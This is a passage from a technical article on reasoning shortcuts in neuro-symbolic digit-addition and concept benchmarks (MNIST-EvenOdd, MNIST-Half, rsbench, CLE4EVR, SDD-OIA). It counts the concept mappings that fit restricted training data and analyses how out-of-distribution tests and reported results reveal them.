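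| One even and one odd digit, one raised and one lowered | 6 + 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Two even or two odd digits on the same side, including doubled digits | 4 + 4 | 18 | 6 |
| Two even or two odd digits on opposite sides | 0 + 8 | 4 | 36 |

The pair 0 + 1 requires s + (1 + u) = 1, so s + u = 0. Neither shift can be negative, so both must be zero, and this one new pair removes all 35 shortcuts. The pair joins the two paths into one connected group, with 0 and 9 on the same side, but doesn't create an odd cycle. If the outputs could take any real value, the task would still have infinitely many solutions.

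The pair 6 + 1 also connects the two halves, but its equation, (6 − s) + (1 + u) = 7, only requires that s = u. Six solutions remain, one for each row of the earlier table, including the complete exchange of even and odd values. A designer who adds one mixed pair to connect the two halves therefore has about an even chance of removing every shortcut, and otherwise five remain.

Adding 4 + 4 to the training pairs fixes the even digits but doesn't narrow down the odd ones, so six solutions remain here as well. Adding 0 + 8 rules out no solutions, because the value assigned to 0 goes up by as much as the value assigned to 8 goes down, and the sum is 8 in all 36 solutions.

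No set of eight pairs would have been enough to fix the digits. With ten points and at most eight lines, the drawing always has at least two separate groups with no cycle of any kind. A digit missing from training forms its own group. Only one of these groups can contain both 0 and 9, so another keeps a free shift. Some sets of nine pairs are enough, as MNIST-EvenOdd with 0 + 1 shows, but others are not.

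Nor is it enough for every possible label to occur. Bortolotti and colleagues write that separate processing avoids shortcuts in digit addition if the training set covers all sums from 0 to 18. This is true if it covers every combination of digits. If it merely contains one pair for each sum, it can fail, as in this set:

$$
\begin{gathered}
0+0,\ 0+1,\ 1+1,\ 0+3,\ 1+3,\ 0+5,\ 2+4,\ 0+7,\ 1+7,\ 0+9, \\
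1+9,\ 5+6,\ 3+9,\ 5+8,\ 7+7,\ 7+8,\ 7+9,\ 8+9,\ 9+9
\end{gathered}
$$

All 19 sums and all ten digits occur in the training data, but 2 and 4 occur only with each other. A model can assign them any two digit values that add up to 6 and still get every training sum right, so there are seven solutions. Whether the training data fix the digits depends on which digits the pairs connect, and a list of labels doesn't contain that information.

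Labels for individual digits remove shortcuts in the same way as new pairs. Labeling one digit in a connected group forces that group's shift to be zero. MNIST-EvenOdd has two groups with a free shift, so it needs two labels, one in each group. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* labels the digits 4 and 9 and reports that this leaves only the intended solution. The repair algorithm of Takemura and colleagues, which adds known digit values until no shortcut is left, also needed two. Labeling 4 and 8 would leave the odd digits ambiguous, because both labels are in the even group and the second adds nothing to the first.

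### Training on all even pairs

Suppose the training set contains all 25 ordered pairs of even digits and no odd digits. It then includes 0 + 0, 2 + 2, 4 + 4, 6 + 6 and 8 + 8, each of which determines the value of its digit, so the even digits have no free shift left. Far fewer pairs would be enough, such as the four even pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd together with 4 + 4. The pairs of two different even digits would also be enough, since they contain triangles.

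No training equation contains an odd digit, so the labels don't constrain the values of the five odd digits. Each can take any of ten values, which gives 10⁵ = 100,000 functions that are correct for the even digits. All of them fit the training data perfectly, but only one maps every digit to its true value.

Under the usual definitions, those 99,999 functions are reasoning shortcuts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* requires the learned concepts to match the true ones for every possible input, including those that never occur in training. Takemura and colleagues count every valid mapping other than the intended one. By either definition, training on all even pairs looks far worse than MNIST-EvenOdd, with 99,999 shortcuts compared with 35.

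That comparison is misleading because the two figures describe different failures. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network can label a 4 as a 9 even after training on many pairs that contain a 4. If all 16 ordered pairs are equally common, 1,680 of the 6,720 training examples include a 4, so the network has learned the wrong meaning for a digit it has often seen. After training on all even pairs, the network correctly labels every digit it has seen and makes errors only on digits absent from training. It probably won't label a 7 correctly, since the even pairs contain no 7s and an optimal network gives the odd outputs no probability on any training image. This is an ordinary case of missing data, and most people would not call it a shortcut.

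It therefore helps to count twice, once over all digits and once over only the digits that occur in training:

| Training pairs | Solutions over all ten digits | Solutions over the digits that occur |
|---|---|---|
| All eight pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd | 36 | 36 |
| Only its four even pairs | 600,000 | 6 |
| All even pairs | 100,000 | 1 |

The last column is more useful for judging whether the labels can lead a network to misread digits it was trained on. The middle column matters to anyone planning to use the digit reader on new digits. All of this assumes that the model is given the rule of addition. A model that must also learn the rule can fit all the even pairs and still misread the even digits.

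### MNIST-Half and the range of values

The same method works for MNIST-Half, which has the digits 0 to 4 and the training pairs 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Counting both orders, these cover 7 of the 25 ordered combinations.

The drawing has two groups. The 0 and the 1 form one of them, and the line from the 0 to itself fixes both. The other group is the path 3–2–4, which has no odd cycle, so one shift remains:

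$$\alpha(2) = 2 + s, \quad \alpha(3) = 3 - s, \quad \alpha(4) = 4 - s$$

The number of solutions depends on which values the network can output. In the BEARS experiments, the last layer of the digit reader has ten outputs for two digits, so each digit can take five values, from 0 to 4. A negative shift would raise the 4 above this range, and a shift greater than 2 would raise the 2 above it, so the shift must be 0, 1 or 2. These shifts give the intended reading and the two shortcuts already mentioned, which read the digits 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2, 3 or as 4, 1, 2. Marconato and colleagues give the same count in the BEARS paper. Labeling any one of the three digits rules out both shortcuts.

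If a network that could output all ten digits were trained on the same pairs, s could run from −2 to 3. This would add three solutions, which read the digits (2, 3, 4) as (0, 5, 6), (1, 4, 5) or (5, 0, 1). The number of shortcuts would rise from two to five, with the same images, labels and rule. Giving the network more outputs than there are digits in the data therefore makes the task more ambiguous.

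Papers that count solutions do not always state the range of values a digit can be read as, and sometimes they change it partway through. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* also uses a small task with the pairs 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, in which a model predicts the sum, the product or both. Drawing each pair as a line between its digits gives the path 3–1–0–2, which has no odd cycle, and its shift can be 0 or 1. These shifts give the two solutions that the appendix lists for the sums. One is the intended solution, and the other reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4, which is possible only if the range includes 4.

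The appendix counts 2 · 4 = 8 solutions for the products. The 1 and the 3 can keep or swap their values, because their product is 3 either way. The 0 has to stay 0. The 2 occurs only in a product with 0, so it can take any allowed value. The factor of 4 implies four allowed values, presumably 0 to 3. With that range, the sums would have no shortcut, because the 3 could not become a 4. With the values 0 to 9, the sums would have two solutions, as listed, but the products would have twenty.

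## Which unseen combinations expose a shortcut

A network that has learned one of the 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd gives the right sum for every training pair, so exposing it requires other test data. Some unseen pairs won't expose it either, because the shortcut gives the right sum for them too.

### New pairs, new digits and new rules

An OOD split can combine familiar values in new ways, contain values that never occurred in training, or keep the concepts and change the rule. A low score means something different in each case. The existing terminology does little to distinguish these cases. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of "combinatorial generalization" and that some use it interchangeably with "compositional generalization".

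The same work gives a standard example of a new combination of familiar values: a model trains on blue circles and red squares and then has to deal with blue squares. In digit addition, the equivalent is a new pair of digits that both occurred in training. If the network reads the images separately and the rule is given, a wrong sum means that it has misread at least one familiar digit. Sloppy handwriting causes some of these errors, and the error rate on familiar pairs shows roughly how many to expect. A shortcut produces regular errors instead. For example, a network that raises both the 0 and the 2 by 3 gives 8 for every 0 + 2. (A network that reads the two images together can fail in another way, by reading all the training pairs correctly and misreading only the new one.)

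Test results are harder to interpret when the combinations include values that never occurred in training. If a network trained on all the even pairs outputs only even digits, it gets the sum wrong for each of the 50 ordered pairs of an even and an odd digit. Many of the shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd also get all 50 wrong, but unlike that network, they misread digits that did occur in training.

Designers can avoid this confusion by including every value somewhere in training. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a study of image generators, does this for properties such as color and shape, because a held-out combination would otherwise test an unseen value instead of an unseen pairing. It also reports that the number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the number of examples. Including every value makes failures easier to interpret, but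 it doesn't rule out shortcuts.

If the rule changes, even a training pair can expose a shortcut. A network that reads both 0 and 6 as 3 gets their sum right, but if the rule becomes multiplication, it answers 9 instead of 0. Some pairs don't expose a shortcut under the new rule either. The solution with u = 4 swaps 1 and 5, so it gets both 1 + 5 and 1 × 5 right. It fails on 1 × 9, because it reads both digits as 5 and answers 25 instead of 9.

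Some shortcuts are exposed only when the rule that determines the label changes. A model that swaps 0 and 1 in two-bit XOR still predicts the correct label for all four combinations, so none of them exposes the shortcut. If the label instead records whether both bits are 1, the same model is wrong on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

This kind of test suits a predictor such as DeepProbLog, where the programmer can replace the clause that states the rule. A model that has learned its own inference layer has no such clause, so someone would have to train a new layer. A low score could then be due to the new layer, the concepts, or both.

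### What each shortcut scores

Take the even half of MNIST-EvenOdd first. Training covers 8 of the 25 ordered pairs of even digits, which leaves 17 unseen. A shortcut with shift s raises the 0, 2 and 4 by s and lowers the 6 and 8 by s. With s = 3, for example, the network reads 0 and 6 as 3, and 2 and 8 as 5. Its sums for four of the unseen pairs are:

| Unseen pair | Network's sum | Correct sum |
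|---|---|---|
| 0 + 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 |
| 2 + 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 |
| 0 + 2 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 2 |
| 6 + 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 14 |

The pairs 0 + 8 and 2 + 6, in either order, each contain one raised and one lowered digit, so the two errors cancel, as they do in the training pairs. The other 13 unseen pairs contain two raised or two lowered digits, so their sums are off by twice the shift. Every even shortcut therefore gets 4 of the 17 unseen pairs right, whatever its shift. All six solutions for the even digits would get a perfect score on a test of only those four pairs.

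The odd half works the same way, with shift u and the pairs 1 + 7 and 3 + 5 in both orders. That leaves the 50 mixed pairs. In 24 of them, both digits go up or both go down, so the sum is off by s + u. In the other 26, one digit goes up and the other down, so the sum is off by the difference between s and u, and is right if they are equal.

If every unseen pair is equally common in the test, the 36 solutions have the following expected label accuracy:

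| Shifts | Number of solutions | Same-parity pairs right, of 34 | Mixed pairs right, of 50 | All pairs right, of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both zero (intended reading) | 1 | 34 | 50 | 84 (100%) |
| Equal, not zero | 5 | 8 | 26 | 34 (40%) |
| Exactly one is zero | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 (25%) |
| Different, neither is zero | 20 | 8 | 0 | 8 (10%) |

No shortcut scores above about 40 percent, and the 35 shortcuts average 18 percent, so a model that scores 90 percent cannot have learned one of them outright. Low scores don't reliably indicate how many digits a model reads correctly. A model with equal non-zero shifts misreads all ten digits but still gets 40 percent of the sums right. If only one shift is zero, the model reads half of the digits correctly but scores just 25 percent, because every mixed pair combines a correct digit with a wrong one. Ranking models by OOD label accuracy can therefore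 place a model with worse concepts above one with better concepts.

Scores also depend on which pairs count as unseen. If training used each pair in only one order, a designer could count the eight reversed pairs as unseen, for a total of 92. Every shortcut gets the reversed pairs right, so the scores of the three kinds of shortcut would rise to 46, 32 and 17 percent, even though they read digits no more accurately.

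Published descriptions differ on which pairs the test set contains. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* describes its 960 test examples as unseen mixed pairs, whereas the *rsbench* project page lists 960 in-distribution test examples for the same task and a separate OOD set of 5,040. On mixed pairs alone, a shortcut would score 52 percent if its shifts are equal and 0 percent otherwise, while every shortcut scores 100 percent on in-distribution pairs. The number 960 fits the *rsbench* description well, since it is exactly 60 examples for each of the 16 training pairs, but a designer could just as well draw 960 mixed pairs at random. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which pairs each test contained.

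In the notation of the earlier sections, a combination g exposes a shortcut α if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) \neq \beta(g)$$

A useful split must therefore contain pairs for which the solutions that fit the training data give different answers. For MNIST-EvenOdd, the single pair 0 + 1 is enough. The shortcuts compute its sum as 1 + s + u, which is wrong for all 35 of them. Adding this pair to the training data removes all the shortcuts for the same reason. A test with only the pairs that combine a raised and a lowered digit, such as 6 + 1, would contain 26 ordered mixed pairs, but the five shortcuts with equal shifts would still get them all right.

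The wrong sums can also show which shortcut the network has learned, without anyone looking at its digit outputs. Suppose it gives 6 for both 0 + 1 and 0 + 5. The first answer means that s + u = 5 and the second that s − u = 1, so s = 3 and u = 2.

Digit addition is unusually convenient in this respect. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), which studies models that apply sequences of operations, points out that unseen combinations can differ from the training data by an unknown amount. It concludes that many positive results in that literature may be artifacts of benchmark design. The pair 0 + 8 illustrates how that can happen. The model adds this unseen pair correctly, but its success doesn't show whether it has learned what a 0 is.

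### The continual-learning data sets

The earliest of these tests come from the continual-learning paper by Marconato and colleagues. MNAdd-Shortcut has 13,800 examples, including 2,800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. A separate out-of-distribution set has 4,000.

The second task contains all sums of two odd digits, including doubled ones such as 3 + 3, so the odd digits have no free shift. A model that fits both tasks can therefore have a shortcut only in the even digits. If training includes both orders of the even pairs, 67 pairs are unseen, and each of the five possible shortcuts gets 4 of them right, or 6 percent. If training includes only one order, 71 pairs are unseen, and each shortcut gets 8 right, or 11 percent.

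The paper also introduced a control without shortcuts, MNAdd-Seq, with 42,000 training examples (8,400 of them for validation) and 6,000 for testing. It splits digit addition into nine tasks with two sums each, from 0 and 1 up to 16 and 17. Each task severely restricts the support, but together they contain every pair except 9 + 9. A model that learns the wrong digits has forgotten earlier tasks or trained badly, because the labels from all nine tasks together fit only the intended digits.

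CLE4EVR replaces digits with computer-generated scenes of two objects. The model has to predict whether the objects have the same color, the same shape, both or neither. Each of the five tasks uses two of ten colors and two of ten shapes, and no two tasks share a color or shape. The data set has almost 5,500 training examples, 500 for validation and 2,500 for testing. Its OOD test pairs training objects in combinations that the model has not seen.

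Such a test works well against a model that uses one value for several colors. In an extreme case, a model has only two color values and two shape values, and reuses them in every task. Two objects from different tasks always differ in both respects, so the right answer is "neither". The model takes their colors to be the same half of the time and their shapes to be the same half of the time, so it answers "neither" for only a quarter of such pairs. (Marconato and colleagues report an OOD accuracy of about 25 percent for models without concept labels, although other mistakes could produce the same figure.)

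A model that gives every color its own value but mixes up the names would pass no matter which objects the test combines. This is a good reason to also report concept accuracy on the OOD set, as the paper does.

### The data sets and generators of rsbench

The benchmark suite rsbench collects several of these tasks, adds new ones and provides code for training and evaluation. Its project page gives these sizes for the ready-made data:

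| Data set | Training | Validation | Ordinary test | OOD test | What is new in the OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | 6,720 | 1,920 | 960 | 5,040 | Pairs of digits |
| MNAdd-Half | 2,940 | 840 | 420 | 1,080 | Pairs of digits |
| Kand-Logic | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none | – |
| BDD-OIA | 16,082 | 2,270 | 4,572 | none | – |
| SDD-OIA | 6,820 | 1,464 | 1,464 | 1,000 | The rule |

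The sizes of the two digit datasets are consistent with 420 training examples for each ordered training pair and 60 OOD examples for each unseen pair. MNAdd-EvenOdd has 6,720 training examples (16 × 420) and 5,040 OOD examples (84 × 60), while MNAdd-Half has 2,940 (7 × 420) and 1,080 (18 × 60). If the designers built the datasets this way, the assumption that pairs are equally common holds.

MNAdd-Half is a stricter test than MNAdd-EvenOdd. Its OOD examples contain only the digits 0 to 4, all of which occur in training. The training pairs determine how 0 and 1 are read, so every solution gets 1 + 1 right. A shortcut misreads 2, 3 and 4, and it fails on the other 17 unseen pairs because none of them combines two digits whose errors cancel. Its expected score is therefore 1 in 18, or about 6 percent. This also holds for the additional shortcuts that appear when the network has ten outputs per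 digit. A score of 30 percent would be far above what a shortcut gets on MNAdd-Half, although it would be within the range of shortcut scores on MNAdd-EvenOdd.

In Kand-Logic, each input consists of three pictures, each containing three objects. The objects are squares, triangles or circles in red, blue or yellow, and the model has to decide whether the pictures follow a common pattern, such as all objects having the same color. Each of the nine objects can have any of nine combinations of shape and color, so there are 9⁹, or about 387 million, possible inputs. The 4,000 training examples cover only a tiny fraction of these, so an ordinary test input will usually show a combination that the model has never seen. The ordinary test set is still not an OOD split, because the support depends on which combinations the data source can produce, and the test inputs come from the same source as the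 training inputs.

An OOD split with new combinations would leave some Kand-Logic shortcuts undetected. If the patterns depend only on whether colors or shapes are the same or different, a model can permute the three color names and the three shape names in 6 × 6 = 36 ways without changing any label. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) proposes treating shortcuts that differ only by such a symmetry as a single failure. That seems sensible for counting failures, but it doesn't help a user who needs the model's "red" concept to correspond to the color red.

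BDD-OIA consists of real dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts, and the model has to predict which of four actions are safe (driving forward, stopping, turning left or turning right). SDD-OIA is its synthetic counterpart. Its generator picks a label, picks a set of concepts that leads to that label, and renders a 3D traffic scene with those concepts. A designer can therefore choose which combinations go into each split, which is hardly possible with footage from real roads.

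The published OOD test for SDD-OIA changes the rule instead of using this option to withhold combinations. As in the ambulance example, a vehicle may cross a red light in an emergency. In a simplified version with only pedestrians and red lights, a model that reports a red light for either would wrongly drive on in both situations that involve a pedestrian. A model that reports a pedestrian for either would make a single, safer mistake, by stopping at a red light that it may cross. Under the original rule, both models are right in all four situations. Failing this test is therefore evidence of wrong concepts, but not that missing combinations caused them. The test also provides little evidence about confusions that the exception doesn't affect, such as between a green light and a clear road, which both permit driving forward.

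For other splits, rsbench has generators with configuration files:

- MNMath produces systems of equations with images of digits. The designer chooses the equations, and the model has to predict all the results at once. The project page describes a model that swaps 3 and 4, solves its training system perfectly and then gives 5 for 2 + 4.
- MNLogic shows a row of zeros and ones and asks whether they satisfy a logical formula. XOR is the default, but the generator can also write random formulas of a chosen length, leaving out clauses that are always true or always false.
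- Kand-Logic lets the designer set the number of pictures, the number of shapes in each and the pattern.
- CLE4EVR has changed since its continual-learning version. A scene can now contain more than two objects, and the default rule asks whether at least two of them share both color and shape. The designer can change the rule and the number of objects, and decide whether objects may hide one another.
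- SDD-OIA gives control over the labels, concepts and images in each split.

Before rendering any images with the generators, a designer can use the counting program countrss to check how many solutions remain if, for instance, training includes only a quarter of the combinations. The program works from the rule and the training combinations, so the designer still has to choose test combinations on which those solutions disagree.

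### Can a model be blamed for an ambiguous training set?

All of these tests are open to the objection that they penalize a model for learning the wrong reading of the digits when 36 readings fit the training data equally well. A person who didn't know our numerals and had only the eight equations of MNIST-EvenOdd could not work out what a 4 stands for either. In the BEARS paper, Marconato and colleagues themselves write that a model has no reason to prefer one of several equally good solutions. The ambiguity is also deliberate, according to *Right for the Right Reasons*, which says the support is restricted to induce shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) likewise attributes the wrong readings in MNIST-Half to biased training data.

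On this view, the best a model can do is be uncertain. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses the term "confusion set" for the readings that the labels do not distinguish. It criticizes predictors that treat the concepts as independent because they commit to one of these readings without evidence, and it aims for a model that spreads its probability as evenly as possible over the set.

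But label accuracy doesn't reward such a model. Suppose an ensemble gives equal weight to each of the 36 solutions for MNIST-EvenOdd. For 0 + 1, only the intended reading gives the sum 1, so the correct label gets a probability of 1/36. The most probable label is 6, because six of the solutions have shifts that add up to 5. The ensemble gets the sum wrong even though it is as uncertain as the data warrant. To distinguish it from a model that is confidently wrong, a test also has to measure confidence. The BEARS paper takes this approach, with the goal of low confidence in ambiguous concepts and high confidence in the rest.

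The objection is correct for a network that learns only from the sums. But training methods also use other information, which can help determine the concepts where the labels don't. The tests are therefore more reasonable as a measure of whether the method, the data and the prior assumptions together determine the concepts. For instance, requiring every digit to have its own value removes all but one of the 35 shortcuts before training starts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* adds one labeled image for each of the ten digits. The data archive for rsbench, published under the title *A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), includes image features for BDD-OIA from a network already trained to detect objects in traffic scenes.

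A low score is useful to know about whether the network or the training set caused it. An engineer who wants to reuse a digit reader needs to know whether its outputs mean what their names suggest. But methods are harder to compare when their scores also depend on the training data. If one method had ten labeled digits and another had none, a gap between their OOD scores may reflect the labels more than the algorithms, so a fair comparison has to state what each method was given.

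It would also help to report one score for the unseen pairs whose sums the training data determine and another for the rest. In MNIST-EvenOdd, all 36 solutions agree on eight unseen pairs, namely 0 + 8, 2 + 6, 1 + 7 and 3 + 5 in both orders. The training data therefore determine these sums for a network that reads the digits separately, so the objection doesn't apply to failures on them. Results on the other 76 pairs depend on what the method adds to the labels. In MNAdd-Half, the data determine only one unseen pair, 1 + 1.

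## How trained models behave on restricted support

To measure how often networks learn a wrong reading of the concepts, researchers train models and score their label and concept predictions separately. Counting the wrong readings that fit a training set does not give this frequency. In the experiments below, models trained on a few combinations without concept labels often predict the labels for those combinations correctly but get nearly all the concepts wrong.

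### Separate scores for labels and concepts

Label accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the right label. Concept accuracy is the share of concept values it predicts correctly, which in digit addition means the share of digit images it reads correctly. Both can be calculated on familiar combinations and on an OOD split. If a network reads the two images separately, its concept accuracy should be about the same on both, because a 4 looks the same next to a 6 as next to a 1. Its label accuracy can still drop sharply on new pairs, because digit errors that cancel in the sum on familiar pairs usually don't cancel on new ones.

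Many papers report F1 scores instead. For the digit 4, precision is the share of images read as a 4 that really show a 4, and recall is the share of 4s that the network reads as a 4. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare digit counts as much as a common one. It can differ considerably from accuracy. The familiar pairs in MNAdd-EvenOdd have only three sums (6, 10 and 12), and half of the pairs add up to 10, so a model that always answers 10 has an accuracy of 50 percent but a macro F1 of 0.22. For the ten digits, random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.10.

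A concept confusion matrix has a row for each true value and a column for each predicted value. If the model has learned the intended concepts, the entries lie on the diagonal. A shortcut produces a regular pattern off the diagonal. For example, with a shift of 3 on the even digits, the entries in rows 0 and 6 are both in column 3.

Concept collapse measures how many of the columns the model uses. Bortolotti and colleagues define it as

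$$\mathrm{Cls} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

where p is the number of values that the model predicts at least once and m is the size of the matrix. As an example, take the shift s = 1, which reads the even digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7:

| Training pair | Network's reading | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 6 | 1 + 5 | 6 |
| 2 + 8 | 3 + 7 | 10 |
| 4 + 6 | 5 + 5 | 10 |
| 4 + 8 | 5 + 7 | 12 |

The network predicts every label correctly but gets every concept wrong. It maps both 4 and 6 to 5, so it uses four values for five digits. Dividing by the five true values gives a collapse of 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Bortolotti and colleagues, however, count in the denominator, m, every value that occurs in the test as either a true or a predicted value. Here there are nine, from 0 to 8, so the collapse is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56.

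The choice of denominator matters most when a test contains only some of the digits. On even digits alone, the shift s = 5 has a collapse of 0.5 by this definition, although it gives no two digits the same value. If the test contains all ten digits, m is always 10. Even then, low collapse doesn't show that the concepts are right. The shortcut that shifts both halves by 5 has a collapse of zero because it uses all ten values, but it assigns them to the wrong digits.

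Label and concept scores are most informative together:

| Labels | Concepts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The model has learned the intended concepts, at least for the tested combinations |
| Good | Bad | The model has learned a shortcut |
| Bad | Good | The inference layer is wrong |
| Bad | Bad | Training failed, the model forgot an earlier task, or a shortcut fails on new combinations |

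A model that is given the rule of addition is unlikely to predict concepts well but labels badly. If its errors are independent, a network that reads 98 percent of digits correctly gets about 96 percent of sums right. A model with a learned inference layer can do much worse. On Kand-Logic, the concept bottleneck model of Bortolotti and colleagues had a concept F1 of 0.59 but a label F1 of 0.36. They say the label score is low because the model's final linear layer is too simple for the task's rule.

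### The continual-learning experiments

In their continual-learning study, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a sequence of tasks. This adds another source of error, since a network tends to forget earlier tasks as it learns new ones. They compared plain fine-tuning with several methods for reducing forgetting, such as experience replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into later training. Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the model's earlier outputs and trains the model to reproduce them.

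In the control, MNAdd-Seq, the sums determine the digits. DeepProbLog, trained on all nine tasks at once without digit labels, reached about 96 percent label accuracy and 99 percent concept accuracy. When it trained on the tasks in sequence, fine-tuning left both scores at about 7 percent, while DER kept label accuracy at 68 percent and concept accuracy at 81 percent. Forgetting can therefore sharply lower both scores even when the task has no shortcuts.

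On MNAdd-Shortcut, whose even digits are ambiguous, no method got more than 13 percent of the OOD labels right without concept labels. The results for five methods, in percent, were:

| Method | Labels, familiar pairs | Concepts, familiar pairs | Labels, OOD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 59.9 | 49.4 | 10.7 |
| New model for each task | 59.1 | 49.7 | 12.9 |
| Learning without forgetting | 62.2 | 49.1 | 11.1 |
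| Experience replay | 45.0 | 23.8 | 3.0 |
| DER | 41.4 | 19.6 | 7.9 |

The usual scores are averages over two tasks, one with even digits and one with odd digits. If a model read all the odd digits correctly and all the even ones wrongly, we would expect a concept score close to 50 percent. The model would get this score whether it had learned a shortcut for the even digits or forgotten them.

The final model in the second row started from scratch on the second task and never trained on an even digit, so it can't have learned a shortcut from the even pairs. Yet it has the highest OOD accuracy in the table. The roughly 10 percent that Marconato and colleagues report for this test is therefore weak evidence of shortcuts by itself, even though it is in the range a pure shortcut would produce (6 or 11 percent, depending on which reversed pairs occur in training).

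The replay methods' results don't fit a pure shortcut either. A model with a shortcut only in the even digits would still get every familiar label right, but experience replay averaged 45 percent, with a standard deviation of almost 25 points. Its concept accuracy was 24 percent, so it also misread many odd digits, even though the sums in the second task determine them. Training evidently failed in some runs for reasons unrelated to the missing pairs.

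Two other results give clearer evidence. Marconato and colleagues also trained a model on both tasks at once, so it had no earlier task to forget, and its confusion matrix still showed a shortcut. A variant of DER that also stores the true labels came close to the expected scores when a tenth of the training examples had digit labels. It correctly predicted 82 percent of familiar labels, 49 percent of familiar concepts and 5 percent of OOD labels.

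Results on CLE4EVR, the task with pairs of colored objects, are more consistent. Without concept labels, experience replay reached 85 percent label accuracy on familiar combinations but only 10 percent concept accuracy, the same as guessing among ten colors or ten shapes. Its OOD label accuracy was 26 percent. The object detector may account for some of the label errors on familiar combinations, since the researchers counted a prediction as wrong whenever the detector found fewer than two objects.

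The OOD score matches the 25 percent calculated earlier for a model with only two colors and two shapes, but a model that guessed at random among the four answers would also score 25 percent. The high accuracy on familiar combinations makes guessing the less likely explanation. The right answer for all 300 OOD images is "neither", and a test set whose right answers varied would have made the two explanations easier to tell apart.

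### Five models on MNAdd-EvenOdd

Bortolotti and colleagues trained on even and odd pairs together, which removes the problem of forgetting. They ran five types of model with ten random seeds each:

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.06 ± 0.08 | 0.61 ± 0.08 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 0.05 ± 0.06 | 0.70 ± 0.01 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 ± 0.13 | 0.44 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.09 |
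| Ordinary neural network | 0.57 ± 0.38 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.34 |
| Network on CLIP features | 0.62 ± 0.14 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.17 |

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks were given the rule of addition, while the other three had to learn to predict the sum. CLIP is a model already trained to match images with captions, and a new network took its features as input. Only the concept bottleneck model received digit labels, for 100 examples in total of the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9.

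DeepProbLog shows the clearest sign of a shortcut. It gets nearly all sums right, yet its concept F1 is below the 0.10 expected from random guessing. A network that shifts both the even and the odd digits would score below chance because it labels every digit wrong.

If each run learned one of the 36 exact solutions, the average also implies that at most one of the ten runs classified the even or the odd half of the digits correctly. A solution with exactly one shift equal to zero has a macro F1 of at least 0.33, so two such runs would bring the average to 0.07 even if the other eight scored zero.

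A collapse of 0.61 means DeepProbLog used about four of the ten digit values. Of the 36 solutions, eight use four values or fewer, and all eight have two different non-zero shifts. By the calculation in the previous section, each would get only about 10 percent of the unseen sums right, so a model with a label F1 of 0.94 on familiar pairs could be expected to fail on most new ones.

Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.70, which corresponds to three values, the fewest used by any of the 36 solutions. Two solutions use only three values, one with 2, 4 and 6 and the other with 3, 5 and 7. But these models did not fit the sums well (label F1 of 0.66), so they had probably not reached an exact shortcut.

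The concept bottleneck model has by far the best concept score, but that score may come entirely from the digit labels. A model that read the four labeled digits perfectly and every other digit wrongly would have a macro F1 of up to 0.40, close to the measured 0.44. If a model is given the rule of addition, the labels for 4 and 9 alone would determine the other digits, but a model that learns its own inference layer doesn't have this constraint.

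### Concepts in networks that don't output them

The ordinary network and the CLIP-based one have no outputs for digit values, so Bortolotti and colleagues estimated the networks' concepts with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). For each concept, TCAV trains a linear classifier on the network's internal activations, usually those of the second-to-last layer, to separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it. The classifier's weights define a direction in activation space. TCAV counts the concept as present if a small step in that direction would increase the network's output.

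This procedure can introduce errors. A network may represent a digit in a way that a linear classifier cannot capture, and Bortolotti and colleagues warn that TCAV can be wrong even when its classifiers do well on new data. The score also depends on how a concept affects the output, which isn't quite the same as whether the network has recognized it. A low concept F1 for these two models could therefore result from poorly learned concepts or from errors in estimating them.

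The effect on collapse is also uncertain. The paper's main text partly attributes these networks' low collapse to noise from TCAV, but its appendix says TCAV can make collapse look too high. Both are possible, because a single mistaken detection can make an unused column count as used, which lowers measured collapse, while a digit that TCAV never detects leaves its column empty, which raises it. The ordinary network's mean collapse of 0.29 has a standard deviation of 0.34, so the mean describes few of the individual runs.

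These difficulties also affect the suite's results on SDD-OIA, the synthetic driving task, where the OOD test changes the traffic rule:

| Model | Label F1, original rule | Concept F1 | Label F1, changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
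| Network on CLIP features | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

All five models do worse under the changed rule, but their concept scores are a poor guide to which do worst. The CLIP-based network has the lowest concept score but the highest OOD score, and the concept bottleneck model shows the opposite pattern. The ordinary network has no explicit rule to replace, so its score could have dropped from 0.93 to 0.47 whatever concepts it had learned.

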